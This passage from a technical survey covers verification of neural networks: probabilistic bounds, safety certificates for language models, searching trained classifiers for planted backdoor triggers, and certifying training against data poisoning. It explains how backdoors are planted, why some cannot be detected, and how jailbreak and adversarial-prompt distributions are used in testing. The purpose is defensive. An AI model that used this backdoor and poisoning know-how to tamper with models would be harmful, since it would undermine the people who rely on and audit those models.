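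Suppose a network has two independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and breaks a rule whenever x₁ + x₂ > 1.8. The violations fill a triangle of area 0.2²/2 = 0.02 in one corner of the unit square, so the violation probability is 2%. A verifier that answers the standard yes-or-no query reports a counterexample such as (1, 1) and stops. It would do the same if the rule failed on half of the square. Its answer determines the violation probability only when there are no counterexamples, because the probability is then zero.

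### Counting violations

Measuring the set of violations is harder than finding one violation. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that measuring the set is #P-hard even for binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose units are either on or off. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as all the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula.

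The tool NPAQ translates the network and the rule into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the inputs to be counted. It then randomly sorts the solutions into many small groups of roughly equal size, uses a solver to count the solutions in one group, and multiplies that count by the number of groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, where the user chooses ε and δ. This statistical guarantee holds even when violations are extremely rare.

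Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 binarised networks with up to 51,410 parameters. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. They used it to count the misclassified images that differ from a known image in only a few bits, and found that two networks trained to resist such changes were less robust than the ordinary network. They also used it to count how often changing a sensitive feature changes a prediction about a person's income.

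NPAQ also counted how many of the inputs containing a backdoor's trigger get the attacker's chosen answer. This share could differ considerably from the attack's success rate on test images, as expected, because nearly all the inputs that NPAQ counts look like random noise. An attacker would care more about the success rate on real images.

### Splitting the input space

Branch and bound can produce bounds that hold with certainty. In the example, cut the square into four cells of side 0.5. In three of them, x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1.5, so they contain no violations. The fourth might consist entirely of violations, so the violation probability is at most 0.25. Cutting only the undecided cells into four again, and repeating this, gives:

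| Side of the smallest cells | Proved lower bound | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 0.0625 | 0.012 | 0.039 |

The lower bound rises above zero once some cells lie entirely inside the triangle. The last row requires checking 25 cells, including the original square, whereas a full grid at that size has 256.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their tool, PV, works as follows:

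1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability under D.
2. Use bound propagation to find out whether the rule holds everywhere in a box, fails everywhere in it, or neither.
3. If the rule fails everywhere, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it holds everywhere, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the boxes that remain undecided and repeat.

For group fairness, PV bounds each probability in the ratio separately. If the approval rate is between 42% and 46% for women and between 48% and 52% for men, the ratio is at least 0.42/0.52 ≈ 0.81. PV can therefore prove fairness for γ = 0.8 without computing either rate exactly.

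The method is sound, apart from rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues leave for later work. They also prove that it is complete, except in borderline cases such as a ratio exactly equal to γ. The completeness proof requires a slightly different splitting rule from the one in their experiments.

They measured how often ACAS Xu networks break another of the ten rules by Katz and colleagues, assuming uniformly distributed inputs. Two other tools provide a comparison. ProVe_SLR computes the exact rate, and ε-ProVe computes an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence:

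| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate (time) | ε-ProVe's upper bound (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

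For the first and third networks, the upper bound that PV proves in ten seconds is lower than the one ε-ProVe finds in about a minute. In a larger set of 36 cases, PV was faster and also gave a tighter bound in 13.

The number of inputs limits PV more than the number of neurons does. In one benchmark, a network uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and PV checks whether the network treats men and women fairly. With seven inputs and ten neurons, PV took less than half an hour on an old desktop computer. With eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it did not finish within the one-hour limit. With four inputs, increasing the network to 10,000 neurons barely affected the running time. But the larger networks were no better at the task, so they may have learned decision boundaries as simple as those of the smaller ones.

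### Sampling

Sampling usually takes much less computation. You draw n inputs from D, run the network on each and count the violations. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses n and the number of violations to give a range that contains the true violation probability with a chosen confidence. If none of 300 inputs violates the rule, you can be 95% confident that the violation probability is below 1%, because a probability of 1% or more would produce 300 inputs without a violation at most 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% of the time.

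The number of random samples needed to estimate a violation rate doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. For the first ACAS Xu network in the table, a million random encounters would give the rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence. A network with 300 ReLUs can process that many in seconds. PV's range after an hour is much wider, but it is certain to contain the true rate.

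Sampling takes many samples when violations are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is below one in a million, you need about three million samples without a violation. The confidence level applies to the procedure, so up to one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true value.

PV needs a formula for the distribution D that gives the probability of any box. This is possible for independent variables and for Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on each other. But someone has to fit the formula to data, so the resulting fairness proof is about a model of the population. Sampling needs only examples, so a bank could draw them at random from last year's applications and obtain a statistical guarantee about the people who applied.

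### Proving accuracy by reverse engineering

A proof can also use an understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The inputs were uniformly distributed, and the transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

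The most direct proof runs the model on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and that number grows exponentially with sequence length.

Taking the models apart showed that the attention mechanism, which determines how much each position contributes to the output, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The model then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can concentrate on sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assume the worst possible order. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.31%.

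An even shorter proof, with about 2²¹ operations, guarantees only 70.2%, and some others of similar length guarantee just 0.0003%. All of these bounds are proved, but the shorter proofs assume the worst case for every part of the model they don't analyse. These parts look like small random errors that largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to applying the method elsewhere, and it would presumably get worse in models with many layers.

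In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) reverse-engineer an image network by searching for a small part of it that reproduces the whole network's output. They use an ordinary verifier, α,β-CROWN, to prove that the two outputs agree to within a tolerance for every input in a region, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an input distribution D.

### Certificates for language models

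Language models add a second source of randomness to the choice of prompt from D, because they sample each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A certificate may therefore cover the responses to one prompt, the distribution of prompts, or both.

*Lumos* (2025) describes the usual statistical method. A typical specification requires responses to be safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. The certifier draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists similar statistical certificates for biased answers, knowledge comprehension, conversations with several turns, and AI agents' choice of tools.

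In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible responses to a single fixed prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that response. An oracle, such as a list of banned words or a classifier, labels responses as harmful or harmless. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found so far gives a proved lower bound on the probability of harm. The search uses the model's internal activations to guess which branches to explore first, and the bound stays valid, though weaker, when those guesses are bad.

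In tests with a budget of 1,000 tokens on models with up to 14 billion parameters, ordinary sampling never found a harmful response, so its lower bound was always zero. The tree search found a positive lower bound in nearly every case, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. A bound near 10⁻⁶ could matter for a model that answers millions of requests, but 10⁻³⁴ has no practical significance. The upper bounds, between 4% and 28%, are statistical. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

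BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, proves a lower and an upper bound for each prompt. It uses branch and bound, with unfinished responses in place of undecided boxes. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable remaining response and passes it to the oracle if it is complete, or otherwise extends it by every possible next token.

For example, suppose BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.75 and forbidden ones with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.10 is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.75 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9 and safe otherwise, so this prompt is provably risky.

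They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, with 300 prompts per task. On toxicity, Qwen3-4B was provably risky on 54 prompts and provably safe on 142, while Gemma-3-12B was provably risky on 281 and provably safe on one. Verification took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity.

BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky toxicity prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But the sampling method also has to produce proofs, which it does by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses it has sampled. A statistical test would be a much stronger baseline. The budget allows about 78 full-length responses per prompt, and on average at least two thirds of Gemma's responses are toxic. For a typical prompt, 78 responses would easily be enough to show with 95% confidence that more than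 10% of Gemma's responses to it are toxic.

To cover a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw the 300 prompts at random, count the provably risky ones and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. The resulting certificate is statistical, although the verdict on each prompt is proved. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for every model. For code, the figure is at least 27% for every model. For toxicity, it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for three of the other models. (The paper's introduction gives at least 42% for all tasks, which contradicts these results.)

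These are lower bounds on the risk, so they can show that a model is bad but not that it is safe to use. Even a "safe" prompt may produce a forbidden response up to 10% of the time. At that rate, someone who sends it seven times has a better than even chance of getting one. The responses were also limited to 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation required rises steeply with length. BEAVER needs the model's exact token probabilities and covers only sampling at temperature 1, the setting that leaves those probabilities unchanged.

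### When inputs do not come from D

All of these guarantees depend on the input distribution D, and a proof about the wrong distribution is no more useful than a statistical estimate about it. In the unit-square example, the violation probability is 2% for uniform inputs but 100% if an attacker always sends (1, 1).

A weaker bound still holds under some departures from D. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as under D, the violation probability is at most c times the certified bound, so a bound of 1% becomes 10% for c = 10. If instead 95% of users draw their inputs from D and nothing is known about the other 5%, a bound of 1% rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. But someone has to justify these assumptions about users, and they don't hold for an attacker who can choose any input.

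For group fairness, a change in D can alter the verdict even without an attack. Suppose the bank's network approves everyone who earns more than €30,000. In one city, 70% of women and 80% of men earn that much, so the ratio is 0.875 and the network passes at γ = 0.8. In another, the figures are 50% and 80%, so the ratio is 0.625 and the same network fails. The bank would need a new certificate whenever its mix of customers changes.

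One response is to make the distribution D include attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues combine each request with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts (instructions placed before the user's request). For toxicity, this gives a distribution over 5,000 to 10,000 prompts. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives statistical guarantees for language models that judge other models' answers, and one of its test distributions consists entirely of jailbreak attempts.

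This tests a model against known attacks, but a newly invented attack changes the distribution. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, using a different model, system prompt or sampling setting also changes it. Recomputing the certificate for an existing judge takes only one pass over labelled examples from the new distribution. Developers can collect those examples after changing the system prompt, but not for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

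A backdoor is an extreme case, because its trigger may be a phrase that almost never occurs under any distribution D the defender would think of. A network can therefore be certified for nearly all inputs drawn from D, and anyone who knows the phrase can still trigger the backdoor.

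## Checking a trained network for a planted backdoor

In the usual backdoor attack on an image classifier, an attacker stamps a small pattern, called a trigger, on some of the training images and changes their labels to a target label. The trained network still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it gives the target label to almost any image with the trigger. Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) showed in *VPN* how to use ordinary verifiers to search for a trigger directly, instead of waiting for one to turn up among random inputs.

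### One trigger for many images

Let T be a finite set of test images that the network f classifies correctly. A trigger p replaces the pixels in one place with fixed values, so p(x) is the image x with the trigger stamped on it. The network has a backdoor if

there is a trigger p and a label t such that f(p(x)) = t for all x in T.

Planted triggers sometimes fail, so a looser version lets up to k images in T miss the target.

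Local robustness treats each image separately, so each image may have its own harmful change. Suppose a network takes two pixels, a and b, and outputs "yes" if |a − b| > 0.5 and "no" otherwise. T contains a black image, (0, 0), and a white one, (1, 1), and a trigger may replace b. The network outputs "no" for both images, but setting b = 1 changes the output for the black image and setting b = 0 changes it for the white one, so neither is robust. The network still has no backdoor with the target "yes", because the same value of b would have to work for both images, and it must be above 0.5 for the black image and below 0.5 for the white one.

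A robustness proof for a single image in T can still rule out a backdoor. If no trigger of a given size makes f classify that image as t, then no trigger of that size works on all of T.

### How VPN searches

VPN assumes that the trigger is a square of s by s pixels in the same place on every image. It works as follows:

1. Take an image x from T, a position for the square and a target label t.
2. Ask a standard verifier for pixel values in the square that make f classify x as t. All other pixels keep their values from x.
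3. If the verifier finds such values, stamp them on the other images in T. If at most k images miss the target, report the trigger.
4. Otherwise, exclude these exact values and go back to step 2.
5. If no values remain, try the next label or position. If every combination fails, count x as immune.
6. After k + 1 immune images, report that the network has no backdoor.

If a successful trigger existed, it would fail on all k + 1 immune images, because the search from any image it worked on would have found it. But a successful trigger can fail on at most k images, so none exists.

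Step 4 makes this proof hard to complete. Nine grey pixels with 256 possible values each have about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, and the search excludes them one at a time. If many combinations fool the network on x but not on the other images, the search runs until its time limit. VPN then treats this as proof that no combinations remain, so its verdict of "no backdoor" is a proof only if no search ran out of time.

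As written, the algorithm also tries the label that x already has. Most patches leave that label unchanged, so this search almost always runs out of time unless it quickly finds a trigger that also works on the other images. A simple fix is to check each target label separately, using only images from other classes.

### What VPN found

Sun and colleagues poisoned MNIST networks so that a white square in the bottom right corner produces the answer 7. They ran VPN with the verifier Marabou on two small networks, each with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons. T contained 16 images, the triggers were 3 by 3 pixels, and each search had a limit of 30 minutes. They then tried the triggers on two convolutional networks with the same planted backdoor. This table gives the share of test images that each trigger turned into a 7:

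| Trigger | 10 neurons per layer | 20 neurons per layer | Convolutional, 75,242 parameters | Convolutional, 746,138 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted white square | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Found on the 10-neuron network | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| Found on the 10-neuron network | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| Found on the 10-neuron network | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
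| Found on the 20-neuron network | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

These triggers are effective, but the search required each one to work on only one of the 16 images, because Sun and colleagues set k to 15. VPN therefore stopped as soon as the verifier found a patch that fooled a single image, which is an ordinary adversarial example. Only the later tests show that the patches work on other images. A search with a small k, as the definition intends, would have had to use steps 3 and 4, and the experiments don't show how well those work.

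The traffic-sign results are weaker. The planted trigger, a Firefox logo, made a network with 139,515 parameters classify every image containing it as "turn right". Another verifier, nnenum, took 85 minutes to find a trigger for VPN, and that trigger worked on just over 30% of the test images. On a network with 494,251 parameters, it worked on 60%. A trigger that misses 40% or 70% of images doesn't meet the definition for any small k.

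Transferring triggers in this way can expose a backdoor in a network that is too large for the verifier. It can't prove that the large network has none, because a trigger may work on the large network and fail on the small one. Sun and colleagues suggest that a proof that the small network has no backdoor could carry over to the large one under suitable conditions, but they don't work out those conditions.

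VPN also found a trigger in networks trained on clean data. It made one network classify 57.3% of images as a 2, and another 68.2%. Such triggers are universal adversarial perturbations, which *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes as a systemic weakness that can exist without poisoning. Finding a trigger therefore shows that the network is vulnerable, but not that somebody tampered with its training data. Sun and colleagues report no network that VPN proved free of backdoors.

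### Solving for several images at once

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, produced such proofs, with a statistical guarantee. They look for triggers that work on at least a fraction θ of images, and assume that the trigger has a known size and the same position on every image.

The method draws K random images and checks whether a single trigger could work on all of them. For each position the trigger could occupy, bound propagation gives linear constraints that the trigger's pixels must satisfy to fool the network on each image. The pixels are the same variables in all K sets of constraints, so a solver can check whether any trigger satisfies them all. If none does at any position, the K images provably have no trigger in common. If the solver finds a solution, it may not be a real trigger, because the bounds can be loose. The tool then searches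 for a real trigger by optimisation and returns "unknown" if it fails.

A statistical test extends these results to other images. If a trigger must work on at least 90% of images (θ = 0.9) and each set has five images (K = 5), the trigger works on a whole set with probability at least 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. So if such a trigger exists, at most 41% of the sets can be free of a common trigger. Pham and Sun keep drawing sets until the share they can prove free is clearly above or below 41%. With their settings, which allow an error rate of about 1%, 95 sets are enough if the verifier proves every one free.

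The experiments used six clean MNIST networks with 30 to 250 hidden neurons and a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels. At θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the method ruled out a backdoor for 39 of the 40 target labels across the four networks with ReLU or sigmoid activations. This took between half an hour and eight hours per network. At θ = 0.8, the threshold rises from 41% to 67% and the test needs at least 155 sets. As a result, many more runs reached their time limit.

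The other two networks used the tanh activation, for which the bounds are looser. Verification of one timed out in every setting. For the other, the tool found triggers with a success rate of at least 80% for two labels, although nobody had poisoned the training data.

In a larger experiment, Pham and Sun used the first 100 test images instead of random sets. They tried all ten target labels on 51 networks and proved 455 of the 510 cases. They proved every case for the six largest networks, which included convolutional networks and one with 1,024 neurons per layer. Each proof rules out only triggers that work on all of the roughly 90 images that the network doesn't already assign to the target. A backdoor with a 95% success rate would fool all 90 only about 1% of the time, so a network with such a backdoor would usually pass this check.

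The researchers also poisoned 45 new networks. The attack worked on 33 of them, and the tool recovered the planted white square in all 33. Since the researchers had kept only images on which the square was known to fool the network, this tests how well the tool finds a trigger more than how well it decides whether a network has one.

Some attacks need a modified check. For example, a trigger might make a face recognition system mistake Bob for Alice but affect nobody else. Its success rate over all images would be tiny, so you would have to run the check on images of Bob alone. For a trigger with an unusual shape, you can use a square large enough to cover it, though the bounds may then be too loose for a proof. A trigger that the attacker blends into the whole image is even harder to check, and Pham and Sun have no general method for triggers that change from image to image.

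### Small changes to the whole image

In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) study a trigger that changes every pixel slightly. They prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy when an attacker adds the same change δ to every image in a batch, with each pixel of δ between −ε and ε.

The method can also certify a higher accuracy by solving for all the images together. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the correct class leads by at least 0.5 − δ on one image and 0.5 + δ on another. If each image can have its own δ, both may fail, so the certified accuracy is 0%. If they share δ, at most one can fail, and the certified accuracy is 50%.

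Bound propagation computes such linear bounds for a real network, and a mixed-integer program then finds the worst shared δ. The number of integer variables depends on the number of images and classes, not the number of neurons, which let Zeng and colleagues handle convolutional networks for MNIST and residual networks for CIFAR-10. Another theorem extends the result from the batch to the whole distribution. At 95% confidence, this extension lowers the certified accuracy by about 13 percentage points for a batch of 100 images and 1.2 points for 10,000.

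*Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) checks one image at a time, so each image may have its own patch. By VPN's argument, proving k + 1 images robust to every patch of a given size would rule out a backdoor of that size, but a failed proof wouldn't show that the images share a trigger. SABRE, a 2026 verifier from Fukuda and colleagues, compares two nearby inputs rather than searching for one change that works on many. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* aims to make networks easier to certify by training them against a change shared across inputs. It reports better accuracy on ordinary images than earlier certified training, which allows a different change for each input.

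### A detector with a guaranteed alarm

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) detects a backdoor without solving for the trigger. It adds random noise to one image from each class many times and records the labels the network assigns. A clean network should mostly assign each image its own class. If a small trigger leads to the target label, some noisy images will also get that label, so its average share across the images will be too high. The defender trains a few clean networks of the same design on a small set of clean images and computes the highest average share of any label for each network. The detector raises an alarm if the tested network's highest share is unusually large by comparison.

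The detector is certain to raise an alarm, apart from sampling error, if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Δ is the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the alarm threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. π is the lowest probability, over the chosen images, that a stamped image still gets the target label after the noise is added. For s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the limit is about 1.5σ.

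Xiang and colleagues report these results for random triggers with Δ of at most 0.75 and a success rate above 90%:

| Data set | Backdoors covered by the guarantee | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

A white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background has Δ = 3. With s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, guaranteed detection would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2, which is twice the full range of a pixel and would obscure the image. The guarantee therefore covers faint triggers but not the bold patches that VPN searches for.

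### Triggers that work on every possible input

All of these methods rely on a sample of images. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved that deciding whether any single trigger works on every input in a region is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each pixel of the trigger has a finite set of possible values. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice makes a condition true in all cases, and complexity theorists believe that this class is strictly harder than NP. If so, even a polynomial number of calls to a perfect verifier for standard queries couldn't solve the trigger problem. Checking monotonicity is no harder than a standard query.

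Pham and Sun check finite sets of images, for which one standard query with a copy of the network per image is enough, although Wurm presents the theorem as a limit on their method. A finite set also suits backdoor checking better, because Wurm's definition would exclude a planted trigger that fails on some images of pure static.

He also warns against searching over continuous pixel values. In his example, a trigger pixel with the value ½ sends every input to the target, although neither 0 nor 1 does. He suggests this may explain why detectors that search by gradient descent find false triggers in clean networks. The example is less convincing for ordinary images, because a pixel with 256 levels can take the value 128/255 ≈ 0.502, which also works as a trigger in his network.

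### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can detect every backdoor. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier it checks. The paper considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the company alter any input slightly to get the answer it wants. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

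The theorem applies to any classifier if the detector can only send it inputs and see its outputs, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. If the detector can also see the weights and the training data, the theorem covers two training methods and assumes that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden clique in a random graph, are hard to solve. Cryptographers widely believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

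For those training methods, the theorem also limits verifiers:

1. A sound verifier never certifies a network with such a backdoor as free of backdoors.
2. Suppose it is efficient and often certifies honestly trained networks.
3. Its verdicts would then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

An efficient and sound verifier must therefore also fail to certify almost all networks trained without a backdoor. A complete verifier could still settle the question in exponential time.

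Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the results for visible weights cover only networks with one hidden layer. They extend undetectability to deep networks of a restricted form, but for a different kind of backdoor. They also point out that in one of the 2022 results, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage.

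A verifier can still prove that a network has no triggers of a limited class, because this may also be true of a network with a secret backdoor. For instance, it might prove that no fixed patch of 3 by 3 pixels fools the network on 90% of images. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the company's secret changes, which can differ from one input to the next.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. The client can add random noise to every input before classifying it, which neutralises the backdoor if the input changes that trigger it are small enough, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger changes. Alternatively, the company could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data. This is easier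 if the company supplies only computing power than if the client also relies on its expertise to design the training.

If the attacker controls only some of the data, the defender can choose a training method that limits the effect of poisoned examples. *PECAN* (2023) takes this approach and provides certificates against backdoor attacks. The defender must control the training, so these certificates can't help a bank that buys a finished network.

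## Bounding what altered training data can do

A bank that trains its own network can verify the training procedure instead of searching the finished network for a backdoor. The threat is data poisoning, in which an attacker changes, adds or removes training examples to alter the trained network's behaviour. D again stands for the training data and A for the training procedure. Let T(D) be the set of all data sets that an attacker could have made from D. The claim to prove is

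for all D′ in T(D), the network with weights A(D′) has property P.

P might be that the network rejects a particular loan application.

An ordinary verifier takes a region of inputs and bounds the outputs of a network. Here the region consists of data sets, gradient descent replaces the network, and the output is a list of weights. Most methods first compute a region that contains every reachable list of weights, meaning every A(D′) for D′ in T(D), and then prove P for all weights in that region. This proof resembles a standard query, except that the weights have ranges too.

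Computing the region of weights is the hard part. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and, at each step, computes the gradient on a batch of training examples. The gradient measures how fast the average loss on the batch rises as each weight increases, and the step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Classifying an image takes one pass through the network, but training takes a forward and a backward pass for every example at every step. Training on every possible altered data set is rarely feasible, because even with 100 examples and two classes, there are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five labels, and infinitely many ways to change a feature slightly.

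### What the attacker may change

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, define three threat models:

- **Bounded changes:** the attacker picks up to k examples and moves each feature by at most ε and each label by at most ν. For a classifier, changing a label means switching it to another class.
- **Removal:** the attacker deletes up to k examples.
- **Replacement:** the attacker swaps up to k examples for arbitrary ones.

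*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which introduced their method, also covers attackers who add examples.

Every bounding method described below assumes that the attacker may know everything about the training run but can change only the data. They also assume that the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the step size and the number of steps stay fixed. A certificate therefore applies to one run with one random seed, and the bank needs a new certificate if it retrains with a different seed.

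The bank may suspect that its data already contain fakes. If an attacker replaced up to 50 records, then replacing up to 50 records would also restore the clean data, so the clean data set belongs to T(D). A proof that the answer is the same for every data set in T(D) therefore shows that the fakes didn't change the answer. The argument fails if the attacker removed records instead, because deleting more records can't restore the missing ones.

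Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction certified stable if every reachable network gives the same answer, and certified correct if that answer is also right. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples whose predictions are certified correct.

### Two training steps by hand

Suppose we fit the model y = wx to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two points. An attacker may move each label by up to 0.5, so y₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and y₂ between 1.5 and 2.5. The gradient is

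½[(w − y₁) + 2(2w − y₂)] = ½(5w − S), where S = y₁ + 2y₂.

S can take any value from 3.5 to 6.5, and each step replaces w with w − 0.05(5w − S).

1. The first step starts at w = 0 and gives w = 0.05S, so w lies in [0.175, 0.325].
2. The second step gives 0.75w + 0.05S. Substituting w = 0.05S turns this into 0.0875S, so the exact range is about [0.306, 0.569].

Interval arithmetic gives the same range for the first step but a wider one for the second. It bounds 5w − S by combining the smallest w with the largest S, and the largest w with the smallest S, which gives [−5.625, −1.875]. Subtracting 0.05 times this range from the range of w gives [0.269, 0.606].

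The upper end of that interval, 0.606, comes from using w = 0.325 as the starting point and w = 0.175 inside the gradient, though w has only one value at a time. Interval arithmetic also treats the labels in the two steps as independent, although they are the same labels. This doesn't widen the range here, because the highest labels produce the highest w in both steps. Simplifying the update to 0.75w + 0.05S before applying intervals gives the exact range.

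### Why the bounds widen with training

The gap between the exact range and the interval grows quickly as training continues:

| Steps | Width of the exact range | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 4.99 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 51.4 |

The exact range also widens, because the altered labels have more influence the longer training lasts. But its width levels off at 0.6, since w approaches S/5 for any choice of labels. At every step, the interval's width grows by a quarter of its current value, plus 0.15 for the uncertain labels.

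The interval would widen even if the attacker had no influence after the first step. Gradient descent pulls different starting points towards the same optimum, so a second step on clean labels shrinks the true range from 0.15 to about 0.11, but interval arithmetic widens the computed interval to 0.19.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) derives the same rule for neural networks. When you subtract one interval from another, their widths add up. Each gradient step therefore widens a weight's interval by the step size times the width of the gradient's interval, so the weight's interval can never shrink. The paper also shows that the usual proof that gradient descent converges no longer holds once the interval of weights overlaps the range of possible optima.

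They conclude that fewer steps and a smaller step size both help. In their tests, though, certified accuracy rose from 71% at a step size of 0.01 to 75% at 1.0. They attribute the increase to faster convergence, which leaves fewer steps in which errors can build up.

### Interval bounds on every weight

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), the method by Sosnin and colleagues, applies this interval calculation to whole networks. It runs alongside ordinary training and works as follows:

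1. Give every weight an interval of width zero at its initial value.
2. For each example in the batch, propagate the intervals forward through the network to bound its outputs. If the attacker may change features, these have intervals too.
3. Bound the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and propagate these bounds backwards to get an interval for the gradient of every weight.
4. Combine the intervals from all the examples into one interval for the batch's average gradient, allowing for up to k altered examples.
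5. Subtract the step size times this interval from the weight's interval, and continue with the next batch.

For the forward pass, the 2024 version computes both interval bounds and linear bounds like those α,β-CROWN uses, and keeps whichever are tighter. Linear bounds were better for deeper networks, while intervals were sometimes better for wide, shallow ones.

Step 4 depends on the threat model. Suppose a batch has four examples, whose gradients for one weight are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3. If the attacker can remove one example, the lowest possible average is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 and the highest is (2 + 3 + 6)/3 ≈ 3.67. If the attacker can replace one example with any other, the average has no limit, because the new gradient can be arbitrarily large. For this threat model, AGT therefore has to change the training procedure by clipping every gradient to between −κ and κ. With κ = 6,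 replacing one example can move the average anywhere from 0 to 4.25.

For bounded changes to the training data, AGT calculates how much the attacker could change each example's gradient and adds up the k largest gradient changes. This doesn't require clipping.

Two simplifications make these bounds wider than necessary. AGT bounds each weight using the worst k examples for that weight, although a real attacker has to alter the same k examples for all of them. It also allows k altered examples in each batch, even if the attacker can alter only k in total. The certificate is still valid for k altered examples in the whole data set, since no batch can contain more than k of them.

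AGT usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get useful bounds. Larger batches help because k altered examples have less influence on the average.

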